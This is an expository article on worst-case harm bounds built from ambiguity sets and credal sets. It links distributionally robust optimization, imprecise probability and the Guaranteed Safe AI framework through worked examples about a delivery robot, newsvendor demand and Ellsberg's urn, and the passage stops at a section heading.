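# Distributionally robust bounds on harm: ambiguity sets used as credal sets

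## What a worst-case harm bound is and what goes into it

A worst-case harm bound is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, or on an expected loss, that holds under every probability distribution in a chosen set. An ordinary risk estimate comes from one distribution, as when engineers fit a model to test data and use it to calculate the probability of an accident. For a worst-case bound, the analyst decides which distributions the evidence doesn't rule out, then finds the largest risk under any of them.

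Two fields study this calculation, using much of the same mathematics but mostly different terms. Distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research, looks for decisions that do well under the least favourable distribution in such a set. The theory of imprecise probability, which developed in philosophy and statistics, uses the set itself to describe what someone believes or knows.

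### The parts of a guarantee

A bound such as "at most one collision in 2,000 trips" means little without a definition of a collision and a description of the trips. In their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then works out whether, or with what probability, the system meets the specification in the modelled world. For a delivery robot on a pavement, the world model would cover how pedestrians move and how the brakes behave in the wet, the specification might forbid touching anyone, and the verifier would compute the probability that the robot touches someone.

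Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability is no higher than the bound. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. A worst-case harm bound is meant to reach level 9, and does so provided that the true distribution belongs to the ambiguity set.

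Their formal definition allows such sets. Given a state of the world and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which may contain only one. They recommend using sets particularly for people, whose behaviour nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The modeller writes down a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against every behaviour in that class.

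One objection is that a street full of people is too complicated to model at all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself, and that any route to safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and if the ambiguity set is too narrow for the street, the bound will be wrong even though it is precise.

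### Harm as an event and as a loss

Let $Z$ be the outcome of a run. To compute with the specification, we can either define a harm event $A$, the set of outcomes that violate it, and ask for the probability of $A$, or choose a loss function $\ell$, which gives each outcome a number, and ask for the expected loss. The first option is a special case of the second, because if $\ell(Z)$ is 1 when $Z$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of $A$. Any method that bounds expected losses therefore bounds probabilities too.

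Whether to define harm as an event or a loss depends partly on what people can agree on. If the event is any contact, a brushed sleeve and a broken hip count the same. A loss can distinguish them, but someone must then decide how many brushed sleeves equal one broken hip. A middle course is to define several events by severity and bound each, much as safety regulators limit the yearly frequency of accidents of a given size.

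Neither option settles what harm is. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, as a starting point, a causal definition under which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Judged by this definition, a rule such as "the distance between robot and person never falls to zero" rules out some harmless events and allows some harmful ones. A pedestrian who backs into the parked robot and walks off unhurt violates the rule without suffering harm. If a cyclist swerves around the robot at 0.3 m and falls, the fall is a harm that doesn't violate the rule, so even a correct bound on the probability of contact doesn't cover it.

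### Why one estimate is not enough

Suppose the robot completes 1,000 test runs without touching anyone. The natural estimate of its collision probability is zero, but few engineers would trust that estimate. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 per run, the chance of a clean record over 1,000 independent runs would still be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At 1 in 500, it would be about 14%. The clean record suggests that the collision rate is low, but it is consistent with a range of rates.

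More testing narrows the range only if conditions stay as they were during the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. One might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though "probably" is somewhat too strong, because a vehicle with exactly that rate would also complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. If human drivers then get used to such vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold, because the test miles were driven in less aggressive traffic. This is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one the system encounters in use.

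A mathematical proof of safety also holds only relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000 per step and 1,000 steps, a system proven perfectly safe in the model is guaranteed to be safe in reality with a probability of only about 90%.

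Another problem arises even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment on average, because that option tends to be one whose value was overestimated. If three options each have a true value of zero and are estimated with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With thirty such options, the gap is about 2.

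When the options' true values differ, the option with the highest estimate is more often the best one, and the expected disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

In safety work, the developer picks the option with the lowest estimated harm, so the actual harm tends to be higher than the estimate. If a developer tests 20 versions of the robot's controller for 1,000 runs each, and every version has a true collision probability of 1 in 1,000, about seven of them will finish with no collisions. The developer ships one of the seven and reports an estimated collision probability of zero, although that version was only luckier than the others, not safer. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*,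 Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) list other names for this effect, including error maximization, optimization bias and, in machine learning, overfitting.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing. This works if the prior is trustworthy. The robust remedy compares the options by their worst-case values. If the true distribution lies in the set for every option under comparison, then the winner's true expected loss cannot exceed its worst-case value, whichever option wins. This condition must hold for all 20 controllers at once, which is a stronger requirement than holding for any single one.

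### The set and the numbers that come out of it

The ambiguity set, written $\mathcal{P}$, is the set of probability distributions that the analyst allows for when computing the worst case. The worst-case expected loss is

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average under the distribution $Q$ and "sup", the supremum, is the least number that no member of the set exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some member reaches it. Writers on imprecise probability call the same quantity the upper expectation. If $\ell$ is the 0–1 loss for a harm event $A$, the formula becomes $\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} Q(A)$, the upper probability of $A$. The smallest value, with an infimum in place of the supremum, is the lower probability, and the two mirror each other: the upper probability of harm is 1 minus the lower probability of no harm.

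A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents uncertainty about which one is right. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its limit points. Many ambiguity sets already meet this definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a version of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The upper probabilities of the three colours add up to 5/3, so they are not a probability distribution. Now suppose that drawing a blue marble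 costs £3, a yellow one £1 and a red one nothing. The expected loss is $3b + y$ with $b + y = 2/3$, and its largest value is £2, when all 60 of the blue or yellow marbles are blue. Someone who assumed an even split between blue and yellow would have estimated £1.33.

Enlarging an ambiguity set can raise its worst case but never lower it. If the analyst admits every conceivable distribution, the upper probability of nearly any harm is 1, which is safe but useless. Admitting very few gives a small upper probability, but the set may leave out the true distribution. The true distribution may depart from the features the analyst used to build the set, a problem that *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) treats separately from ambiguity within the set.

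### From Scarf to modern robust optimization

Operations researchers usually trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. A newsvendor must order papers before learning the day's demand. Unsold copies cost money and so do missed sales. The textbook solution needs the full distribution of demand, and Scarf asked what to do with only its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. His ambiguity set, as *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) describes it, holds every distribution with that mean and that variance:

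$$\mathcal{P} = \{Q : \mathbb{E}_Q[D] = \mu \text{ and } \operatorname{Var}_Q[D] = \sigma^2\},$$

with $D$ for demand. For an order of $q$ papers, no distribution in this set makes the expected unmet demand larger than

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\mu - q)^2} + (\mu - q)}{2}.$$

If demand has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 122, and the vendor orders exactly 900, the bound is half the standard deviation, or 61 papers. Normally distributed demand would give about 49. The distribution that reaches 61 is odd: demand is either 778 or 1,022, each half the time. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) gives the general formula for Scarf's worst-case distribution, which always puts demand at just two values.

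Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, call Scarf's solution "quite pessimistic" and prefer to limit how far the vendor's cost can exceed the best achievable one. But a pessimistic cost figure need not lead to an extreme decision. In their example, which has the mean and standard deviation above, Scarf's rule gives an order of 915 newspapers when each costs 1 to order. The ideal order would be 911 if demand were log-normal and 926 if it were uniform.

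The stronger complaint is that hardly any newsvendor faces demand with a two-point distribution. Kuhn and colleagues explain that very different distributions can share the same moments (the mean, the variance and their higher relatives), so a set that fixes only moments always includes some distributions that ample data would rule out. Ben-Tal and co-workers in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, instead used neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood contains every distribution within a given distance, called the radius, of a nominal distribution, which is typically the data themselves. The distance can be Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution reweights another, or Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each amount weighted by how far it moves. An analyst with more data can use a smaller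 radius, and at radius zero only the nominal distribution is left.

### From Levi and Walley to the maxmin rule

Philosophers arrived at sets of probabilities by asking what it is reasonable to believe when evidence is limited. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes doubted that every probability has a numerical value. From 1974, Isaac Levi developed the view that a person's state of belief is a non-empty convex set of probability functions, called the credal set. Levi argued that someone may see clearly that a single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed such ideas into a full statistical theory and did much to give the field its name.

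Levi and Walley both insisted on distinguishing cases where a correct probability exists but is unknown from cases where the evidence does not single one out. Test runs under fixed conditions look like the first kind, so one can ask for a set's coverage, which is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the set contains the true distribution. Next year's pavements in a city the robot has never visited look more like the second kind. For harm bounds, the distinction changes the justification for the supremum but not its formula.

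The two lines of work meet in decision theory. In the urn example, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. If each bet is instead scored by its lowest probability of winning, both popular choices score higher than their alternatives, with 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

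Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave this rule an axiomatic foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1989. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms exactly when that person ranks actions by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities. Most of the axioms are standard, but the distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good actions to be at least as good as either. They also weakened the usual independence axiom, so that a preference between two actions must survive mixing both with a constant outcome, but not necessarily with an arbitrary third action.

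With losses in place of utilities, the maxmin rule picks the action $x$ that solves

$$\inf_{x} \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x, Z)],$$

which is the standard problem of distributionally robust optimization. Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves noticed that their set has two readings. It can hold a person's priors, or it can hold the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their theorem bears on the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed by 1950.

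Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, dispute the lesson of the urn. They suggest that people avoid the unknown colours because they suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. Someone who agrees with them can still use a harm bound, since comparing an upper probability with a legal limit requires no view about how to rank gambles. The axioms establish only that there is some closed, convex set of distributions. The hardest question, which the analyst still has to work out, is which distributions belong in that set for a particular robot.

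### The delivery robot

The calculations use an invented robot and numbers small enough to check by hand. The robot makes 1,000 independent test runs under the same conditions. The result of each run is the smallest clearance between the robot and any person, capped at 2 m, so a run with nobody nearby counts as 2 m. The clearance was 0.2 m in ten runs, 0.5 m in 40, and 2 m in the other 950.

| Smallest clearance | Runs | Share of runs |
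|---|---|---|
| 0 m (harm) | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 m | 10 | 1% |
| 0.5 m | 40 | 4% |
| 2 m (cap) | 950 | 95% |

Harm means a clearance of 0, and no run reached it, so any bound above zero rests partly on something other than the collision count. Near approaches are natural evidence to use. A robot that came within 0.2 m ten times seems closer to an accident than one whose clearance always stayed at the cap, although neither has collided. How much those ten runs affect the bound depends on the ambiguity set.

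The analyst first defines the harm, here contact during a single run, because a bound per run and a bound per year of service are different numbers. The analyst then chooses the set, which can be all distributions with a given mean and variance, or a neighbourhood of the test data in Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance. A neighbourhood needs a radius large enough to cover the error from having only 1,000 runs and, if the robot is to work anywhere but the test site, the shift in conditions as well. The analyst computes the supremum only after fixing the set, because someone who sees the bound first can shrink the radius until the answer is acceptable. The operator then uses the bound to decide whether to deploy the robot, slow it down or keep testing. The analyst uses new runs to check the assumptions behind the set, and must choose a new set if those assumptions fail.

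## When an ambiguity set counts as a credal set

An ambiguity set that is closed and convex is a credal set. Its worst-case expected loss $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[\ell(Z)]$ is therefore also an upper expectation, and its worst-case probability $\overline{P}(A)$ of a harm event $A$ is an upper probability, because distributionally robust optimization and imprecise probability take the same supremum over the same set. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to turn credal sets into problems that optimization software can solve. But an analyst's set may not be closed or convex, and even when the numbers agree, the two fields may interpret them differently.

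### Mixtures and limits

Scarf's set of demand distributions is convex. Fixing the mean and variance is the same as fixing the averages of $D$ and $D^2$, and any mixture of distributions that share those averages has them too. Fixing only the variance doesn't give a convex set. Demand that is certainly 0 and demand that is certainly 2 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has variance 1. A list of three rival simulators isn't convex either, because it leaves out their mixtures.

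These gaps don't matter for expected losses. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Halpern (2018) notes in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that, with finitely many outcomes, any set has the same upper expectations as its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. Conversely, two sets that agree on the upper expectation of every loss have the same closed convex hull. If three simulators give collision probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.9%, the upper probability is 0.9% with or without the mixtures. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that the analyst needs to check only the distributions that generate the hull.

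Closing the set takes more care when outcomes form a continuum. Let $Q_n$ be the distribution under which the robot's clearance is always exactly $1/n$ metres, so that contact has probability 0. These distributions converge weakly to one under which the clearance is always 0, and adding that limit to the set raises the upper probability of contact from 0 to 1. The jump occurs because the 0–1 loss is discontinuous at 0. Defining harm as a clearance strictly below 1 cm removes the problem, since every $Q_n$ with $n$ above 100 then counts as harmful. The problem doesn't arise for the robot's table, which has only four possible clearances.

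The loss should also be bounded, because otherwise the worst case can grow without limit. For this reason, Chen and colleagues confine the arbitrary part of their set to a bounded region learnt from the data.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Adding mixtures to an ambiguity set can raise its worst-case CVaR, although it can't raise its worst-case expected loss. Suppose an operator may send the robot to either of two sites. At the depot, every run causes a loss of 1. At the market, 1% of runs cause a loss of 10 and the rest cause none. The CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is 1 at the depot and also 1 at the market, where a tenth of those worst runs cause a loss of 10 and the others cause none. In an even mixture of the sites, 0.5% of runs cause a loss of 10 and 50% cause a loss of 1. The worst 10% then consists of the 0.5% with a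 loss of 10 and another 9.5% with a loss of 1, so the CVaR is 1.45. The CVaR is highest, at 1.82, when one run in eleven is at the depot.

The formula for CVaR explains the increase. For the worst share $\beta$,

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\beta(Q) = \min_{c} \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_Q[\max(\ell(Z) - c,\, 0)] \right\}.$$

For each fixed $c$ the expression in braces is linear in $Q$, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture can have a higher CVaR than any of its components. An analyst who bounds CVaR therefore has to decide whether mixtures are possible. The bound is 1 if the operator will choose one site and stay there, and 1.82 if the robot will divide its time between the sites in an unknown proportion. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023) give axioms for risk measures that depend on both a loss and a set of plausible distributions.

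### Coherent upper expectations and coherent risk measures

Upper expectations obey three rules, whichever set they come from. For bounded losses $X$ and $Y$:

- If $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[Y]$ (monotonicity).
- For any constants $a \ge 0$ and $b$, $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[aX + b] = a\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] + b$. Changing the currency or adding a fixed fee changes the bound in the obvious way.
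- $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X + Y] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] + \overline{\mathbb{E}}[Y]$ (subadditivity).

An ordinary expectation satisfies the last rule with equality, but an upper expectation may not, because the worst distribution for one loss needn't be the worst for another. In Ellsberg's urn, the upper expectation is £2 for the £3 charge on blue and £0.67 for the £1 charge on yellow. For both charges together it is £2, not £2.67, because the 60 marbles of unknown colour can't all be blue and all be yellow. Adding up bounds computed separately for each hazard therefore never understates the bound on the total, but often overstates it.

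Halpern reports the converse, a theorem of the statistician Peter Huber. Any rule for scoring losses that satisfies the three conditions is the upper expectation of some set of distributions, and exactly one such set is closed and convex. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) traces this correspondence, for finitely many outcomes, to Minkowski's theorem on separating hyperplanes. If a distribution $R$ lies outside a closed convex set, a flat surface separates $R$ from the set. The direction perpendicular to that surface defines a loss whose expectation under $R$ exceeds its highest expectation over the set. Together, the upper expectations of all losses therefore identify every distribution outside the set.

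Finance researchers arrived at the same rules by studying how much capital a firm should hold against a risky position. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) called a measure of risk coherent if it has four properties: monotonicity, subadditivity, scaling and a rule for adding cash. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, matched these measures to the theory of Walley, who calls an upper expectation an upper prevision. The main difference is the sign convention. In finance $X$ is usually the future value of a position, so gains are positive, and its risk equals the upper expectation of $-X/r$, where $r$ is what one unit of money grows to in a safe investment. Kuhn and colleagues note that on infinite outcome spaces, the representation by ordinary probability distributions needs an extra continuity condition.

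A firm that uses a coherent risk measure therefore has an ambiguity set, even if it has never written one down. For CVaR over the worst share $\beta$ of a single nominal distribution, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the nominal probability of each event by at most $1/\beta$. (The trouble at the depot and the market came from varying the nominal distribution as well.) If the robot's loss is 2 m minus the clearance, it averages 0.078 m over the 1,000 runs, and its CVaR over the worst 5% is 1.56 m. The distribution that gives this figure multiplies the probability of the near approaches by 20, which puts 20% of runs at a clearance of 0.2 m and 80% at 0.5 m. Contact still has a probability of zero because its nominal probability is zero, so the set for a coherent risk measure can leave out the harms an analyst is worried about.

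Value at risk, which banks have used widely, isn't coherent. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding. Suppose that exactly one of 25 events must happen, each with a probability of 4%, and an insurer sells a policy on each that pays 1 if the event happens. The value at risk of each policy is 0. If the insurer charges that price, it collects nothing and pays out 1 whichever event happens. Pelessoni and Vicig show that value at risk can fail in this way, which is known in imprecise probability as incurring sure loss. In a safety case, the same method would allow a developer to divide an accident that is certain to happen into 25 equally likely types and report a negligible risk for each.

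### When the probabilities of events are enough

A developer who publishes only the upper probability of each event, perhaps one for each severity of accident, can lose information that others need to work out expected losses. Halpern compares two descriptions of a bag of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. In the first, at most 50 marbles are blue and at most 50 are yellow. In the second, there are as many blue marbles as yellow. Every event has the same upper and lower probability under both descriptions. For example, the probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 1/2, and that of drawing red from 0 to 1. Suppose drawing a blue marble costs £2, a red one £1 and a yellow one nothing. The expected cost is exactly £1 under the second description, but can reach £1.50 under the first, when there are 50 blue marbles and 50 red. If someone learns that the marble drawn isn't red, the probability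 that it is blue becomes 1/2 under the second description, but can be anything from 0 to 1 under the first.

Sets that engineers use can lose information in the same way. Suppose the clearance can be 0, 1 or 2 m, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution with an average clearance of at least 1.9 m. The upper probability is 5% for a clearance of 0, 10% for a clearance of 1 m, and 10% for the two together. A distribution with 5% at 0 and 5% at 1 m satisfies these limits, but its average clearance is only 1.85 m, so it isn't in the set. Someone who knew only the upper probabilities of events would calculate a worst average shortfall from 2 m of 0.15 m, when the correct value is 0.1 m. The error is on the safe side, because the set of all distributions that satisfy the event limits always contains the original set.

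Event probabilities do suffice if the set is defined by limits on events to begin with. A contamination set with nominal distribution $P$ contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$, where $R$ can be any distribution at all. This is the same as requiring $Q(A) \ge (1-\varepsilon)P(A)$ for every event $A$. A total variation ball of radius $d$ contains every $Q$ with $|Q(A) - P(A)| \le d$ for every $A$. With finitely many outcomes, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) notes, that is a finite list of inequalities. The ball is then a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes its corners for $K$ outcomes: there are $K(K-1)$ of them, each moving probability $d$ from one outcome to another, provided that every outcome has at least $d$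 to give. For any event $A$ that isn't empty, the upper probabilities are

$$\overline{P}(A) = (1-\varepsilon)P(A) + \varepsilon \quad \text{(contamination)}, \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \min\{P(A) + d,\, 1\} \quad \text{(total variation)}.$$

For these two sets, the analyst can also compute a worst-case expected loss without searching over distributions. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the Choquet integral

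$$\int_0^M \overline{P}(\ell(Z) \ge t)\, dt$$

adds up the upper probabilities of exceeding each level of loss. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, give the corresponding result for lower probabilities. Translated into losses, it makes the integral an upper limit on the worst-case expected loss, and makes the two equal if

$$\overline{P}(A \cup B) + \overline{P}(A \cap B) \le \overline{P}(A) + \overline{P}(B)$$

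for all events $A$ and $B$. Contamination sets and total variation balls both meet this condition. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee it, as Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019) point out in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*.

For the robot with 1% contamination, the upper probability is 5.95% for a clearance of 0.5 m or less, 1.99% for 0.2 m or less, and 1% for contact. The loss is again 2 m minus the clearance, so the corresponding losses are 1.5, 1.8 and 2 m. The integral is $1.5 \times 0.0595 + 0.3 \times 0.0199 + 0.2 \times 0.01$, or about 0.097 m. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for contamination, $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the nominal expected loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible loss, gives the same result. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 gives 0.098 m, because it allows the whole 1% to come from the harmless runs. Under both sets, the upper probability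 of contact is 1%, which is the value chosen for $\varepsilon$ or $d$ and does not depend on the near approaches.

### Three meanings of "at most 1%"

In Walley's theory, a credal set represents a person's willingness to bet. The upper expectation of a loss is the infimum of the fees for which that person would take on the loss. If the upper probability of a collision is 1%, the person would accept a liability of £1 million per collision for any fee above £10,000. Corsato and colleagues also describe a reading from robust statistics, in which someone who doesn't know which member of the set is the true distribution uses the largest expected loss as a precaution. The members may even be the opinions of different experts.

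An engineer who builds an ambiguity set from data usually assumes that there is one true distribution but doesn't trust the sample to match it, and so adds ambiguity on purpose. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, call this ambiguity "hallucinated". With Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, the proportion of colours really is unknown, so the person facing it has no such choice. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximization "nature's subproblem", as if an opponent chose the distribution after seeing the decision, but this opponent is only a device for calculation.

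As a result, "the probability of harm is at most 1%" can mean at least three things. If it is a statement of belief, it gives the terms on which someone would accept the risk, so a reader should ask whose belief it is and what evidence supports it. If the set is a confidence region, the sentence is a claim about a fixed but unknown collision rate, supported by the fact that the procedure behind it rarely produces false claims. If the set is the range allowed to an adversary, the sentence means that the probability of harm stays at or below 1% provided that conditions change by no more than the radius, and it gives no indication of how likely a larger change is. Someone who writes the sentence in a safety case should also state whose belief it is, the confidence level or the permitted change, depending on which meaning applies.

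### Is a 95% confidence set a belief?

A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure with 95% coverage, and coverage theorems give the size the set must have. The case for treating the set as a belief begins with the philosopher David Lewis's principal principle, which Fröhlich and Williamson mention in a footnote. Under this principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should believe to the same degree that it will happen. Before the test runs, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution. If nothing in the results suggests that the set missed it, it seems natural to keep the same degree of belief afterwards. The set also needs no prior distribution, and prices based on its upper expectations can't lead to a sure loss.

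In simple cases, a Bayesian gets nearly the same answer. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit for the robot's collision rate is 0.30%, because a robot with that rate would finish 1,000 runs without a collision only 5% of the time. A Bayesian who initially considered every rate equally probable would also be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.30%.

The argument against treating a confidence set as a credal set is that coverage describes the procedure, averaged over all the data it might have received. Suppose a procedure ignores the data and rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 it reports that harm is impossible, and otherwise it reports that the probability of harm is between 0 and 1. This procedure has at least 95% coverage, but nobody should believe it when it reports that harm is impossible. Real confidence sets are much better than this, but background knowledge can undermine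 them too. If robots of the same model collide about once in 200 runs everywhere else, an engineer should suspect that the clean record was luck, even though a robot with that collision rate would have only a 0.7% chance of such a record.

New evidence can also change beliefs and confidence sets differently. The standard way to update a credal set is to condition each member on the evidence, and Halpern shows that this can prevent learning. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and 66 of the first 99 tosses are heads. This record is $2^{33}$ (more than eight billion) times as probable under the second value. But conditioning keeps both members in the set, so the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Similarly, if runs are independent and a credal set allows collision rates from 0 to 2%, the upper probability of a collision on the next run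 would still be 2% after a million runs without a collision. A confidence set recomputed from those runs would have a far smaller upper limit.

Halpern discusses a remedy that brings the two much closer together, which is to discard any member that gives the evidence less than a fraction $q$ of the highest probability that any member gives it. For the robot, the best-fitting rate is zero, which gives a clean record a probability of 1. With $q = 0.05$, the remaining rates are those that give 1,000 clean runs a probability of at least 5%. The highest is 0.30%, which is also the confidence limit. A larger $q$ discards members faster but is more likely to discard the true one. The agreement with the confidence limit removes much of the objection about learning. It doesn't help an engineer who knows how the other robots have performed, who should add that knowledge to the set before using it as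 a belief.

Even someone who accepts 95% as a degree of belief can't use the confidence set alone as a credal set, because its upper probability leaves out the 5% chance that the true distribution lies outside the set. Suppose the largest harm probability within the set is 1%. Nothing limits the harm probability outside it, so a cautious analyst would count that 5% as certain harm, which gives $0.95 \times 1\% + 5\% = 5.95\%$. This may be far too pessimistic, since a set can miss the true distribution and still give a correct bound on harm. But it shows that the confidence level can matter more than the bound. To support an overall figure of 1%, an analyst could use a 99.9% confidence set with a harm bound of 0.9%, for a total just under 1%.

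## Bounding harm from the mean and variance

One of the simplest ways to build an ambiguity set is to fix a few averages and admit every distribution that has them. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a moment ambiguity set and write it as

$$\mathcal{P} = \{Q \text{ on } \mathcal{Z} : \mathbb{E}_Q[f(Z)] \in \mathcal{F}\},$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the range of possible outcomes, $f$ lists the quantities to average, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the values that the analyst allows for those averages. If $f(z) = z$ and $\mathcal{F}$ holds a single number, the set fixes the mean. Adding $z^2$ to the list fixes the variance as well, as in Scarf's newsvendor problem. With nothing on the list, only the range remains, and the worst-case expected loss is the largest loss that any outcome can cause. The set is convex whenever $\mathcal{F}$ is.

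### A bound that others can check

A moment set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can try them all. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search for one function. Let $g$ be a constant plus a weighted sum of the listed quantities, with weights chosen so that $g$ is at least 1 on the harm event $A$ and at least 0 everywhere else. Then $g$ lies on or above the 0–1 loss for $A$, and

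$$Q(A) \le \mathbb{E}_Q[g(Z)]$$

for every $Q$ in the set. If the set fixes the listed averages exactly, the right-hand side is the same number for every member, so that number is an upper bound on the probability of harm.

The delivery robot's mean clearance over its 1,000 test runs was 1.922 m, and the clearance always lies between 0 and 2 m. The function $g(z) = 1 - z/2$ equals 1 at contact and falls to 0 at 2 m. Its average is $1 - 1.922/2 = 0.039$, so the probability of contact is at most 3.9%. No other straight line gives a tighter bound, because a distribution that puts the clearance at 0 in 3.9% of runs and at 2 m in the rest has the same mean and reaches 3.9%.

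If the analyst also uses the variance, 0.1163 m², then $g$ can be a quadratic. The function $(1 - z/2)^2$ is again 1 at contact and never negative. Over the test runs it averages $0.81 \times 1\% + 0.5625 \times 4\%$, or 3.06%. Most of that comes from the 40 runs at 0.5 m, not from the ten closer approaches. Moving the point where the curve touches zero from 2 m to 1.98 m gives the best quadratic, with an average of

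$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mu^2} = \frac{0.1163}{0.1163 + 3.6941} \approx 3.05\%.$$

This bound is also exact, because a robot that made contact in 3.05% of runs and otherwise kept a clearance of 1.98 m would have the same mean and variance as the test data. Its two clearances, 0 and 1.98 m, both lie between 0 and 2 m, so knowing the range doesn't improve the bound.

The worst distribution puts all its probability on the two points where $g$ touches the 0–1 loss. In *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, Bertsimas and Popescu (1999) state the general result that the best $g$ gives the exact worst case if the listed moments could all change slightly and still belong to some distribution. They credit this result to work by Isii and Karlin around 1960. For an expected loss instead of a probability, $g$ must lie above $\ell$, and the rest of the argument is the same.

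Even a suboptimal $g$ gives a valid bound, so $g$ serves as a certificate. To check the 3.06%, a regulator needs only to confirm that $(1 - z/2)^2$ is 1 at contact and never negative, and then compute its average. The regulator needn't trust, or even see, the software that found the function. The top level in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of verifiers requires a proof short enough for people to read. This one fits on a line, but it still depends on the moments being right.

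Searching for bad distributions gives only a lower bound on the upper probability. Suppose an engineer finds a distribution with the robot's mean and variance and a 2% probability of contact. The upper probability is then at least 2%, but another distribution might give 3%. A safety case that reports only the worst distribution found therefore contains no upper bound.

### Chebyshev's inequality in one dimension and several

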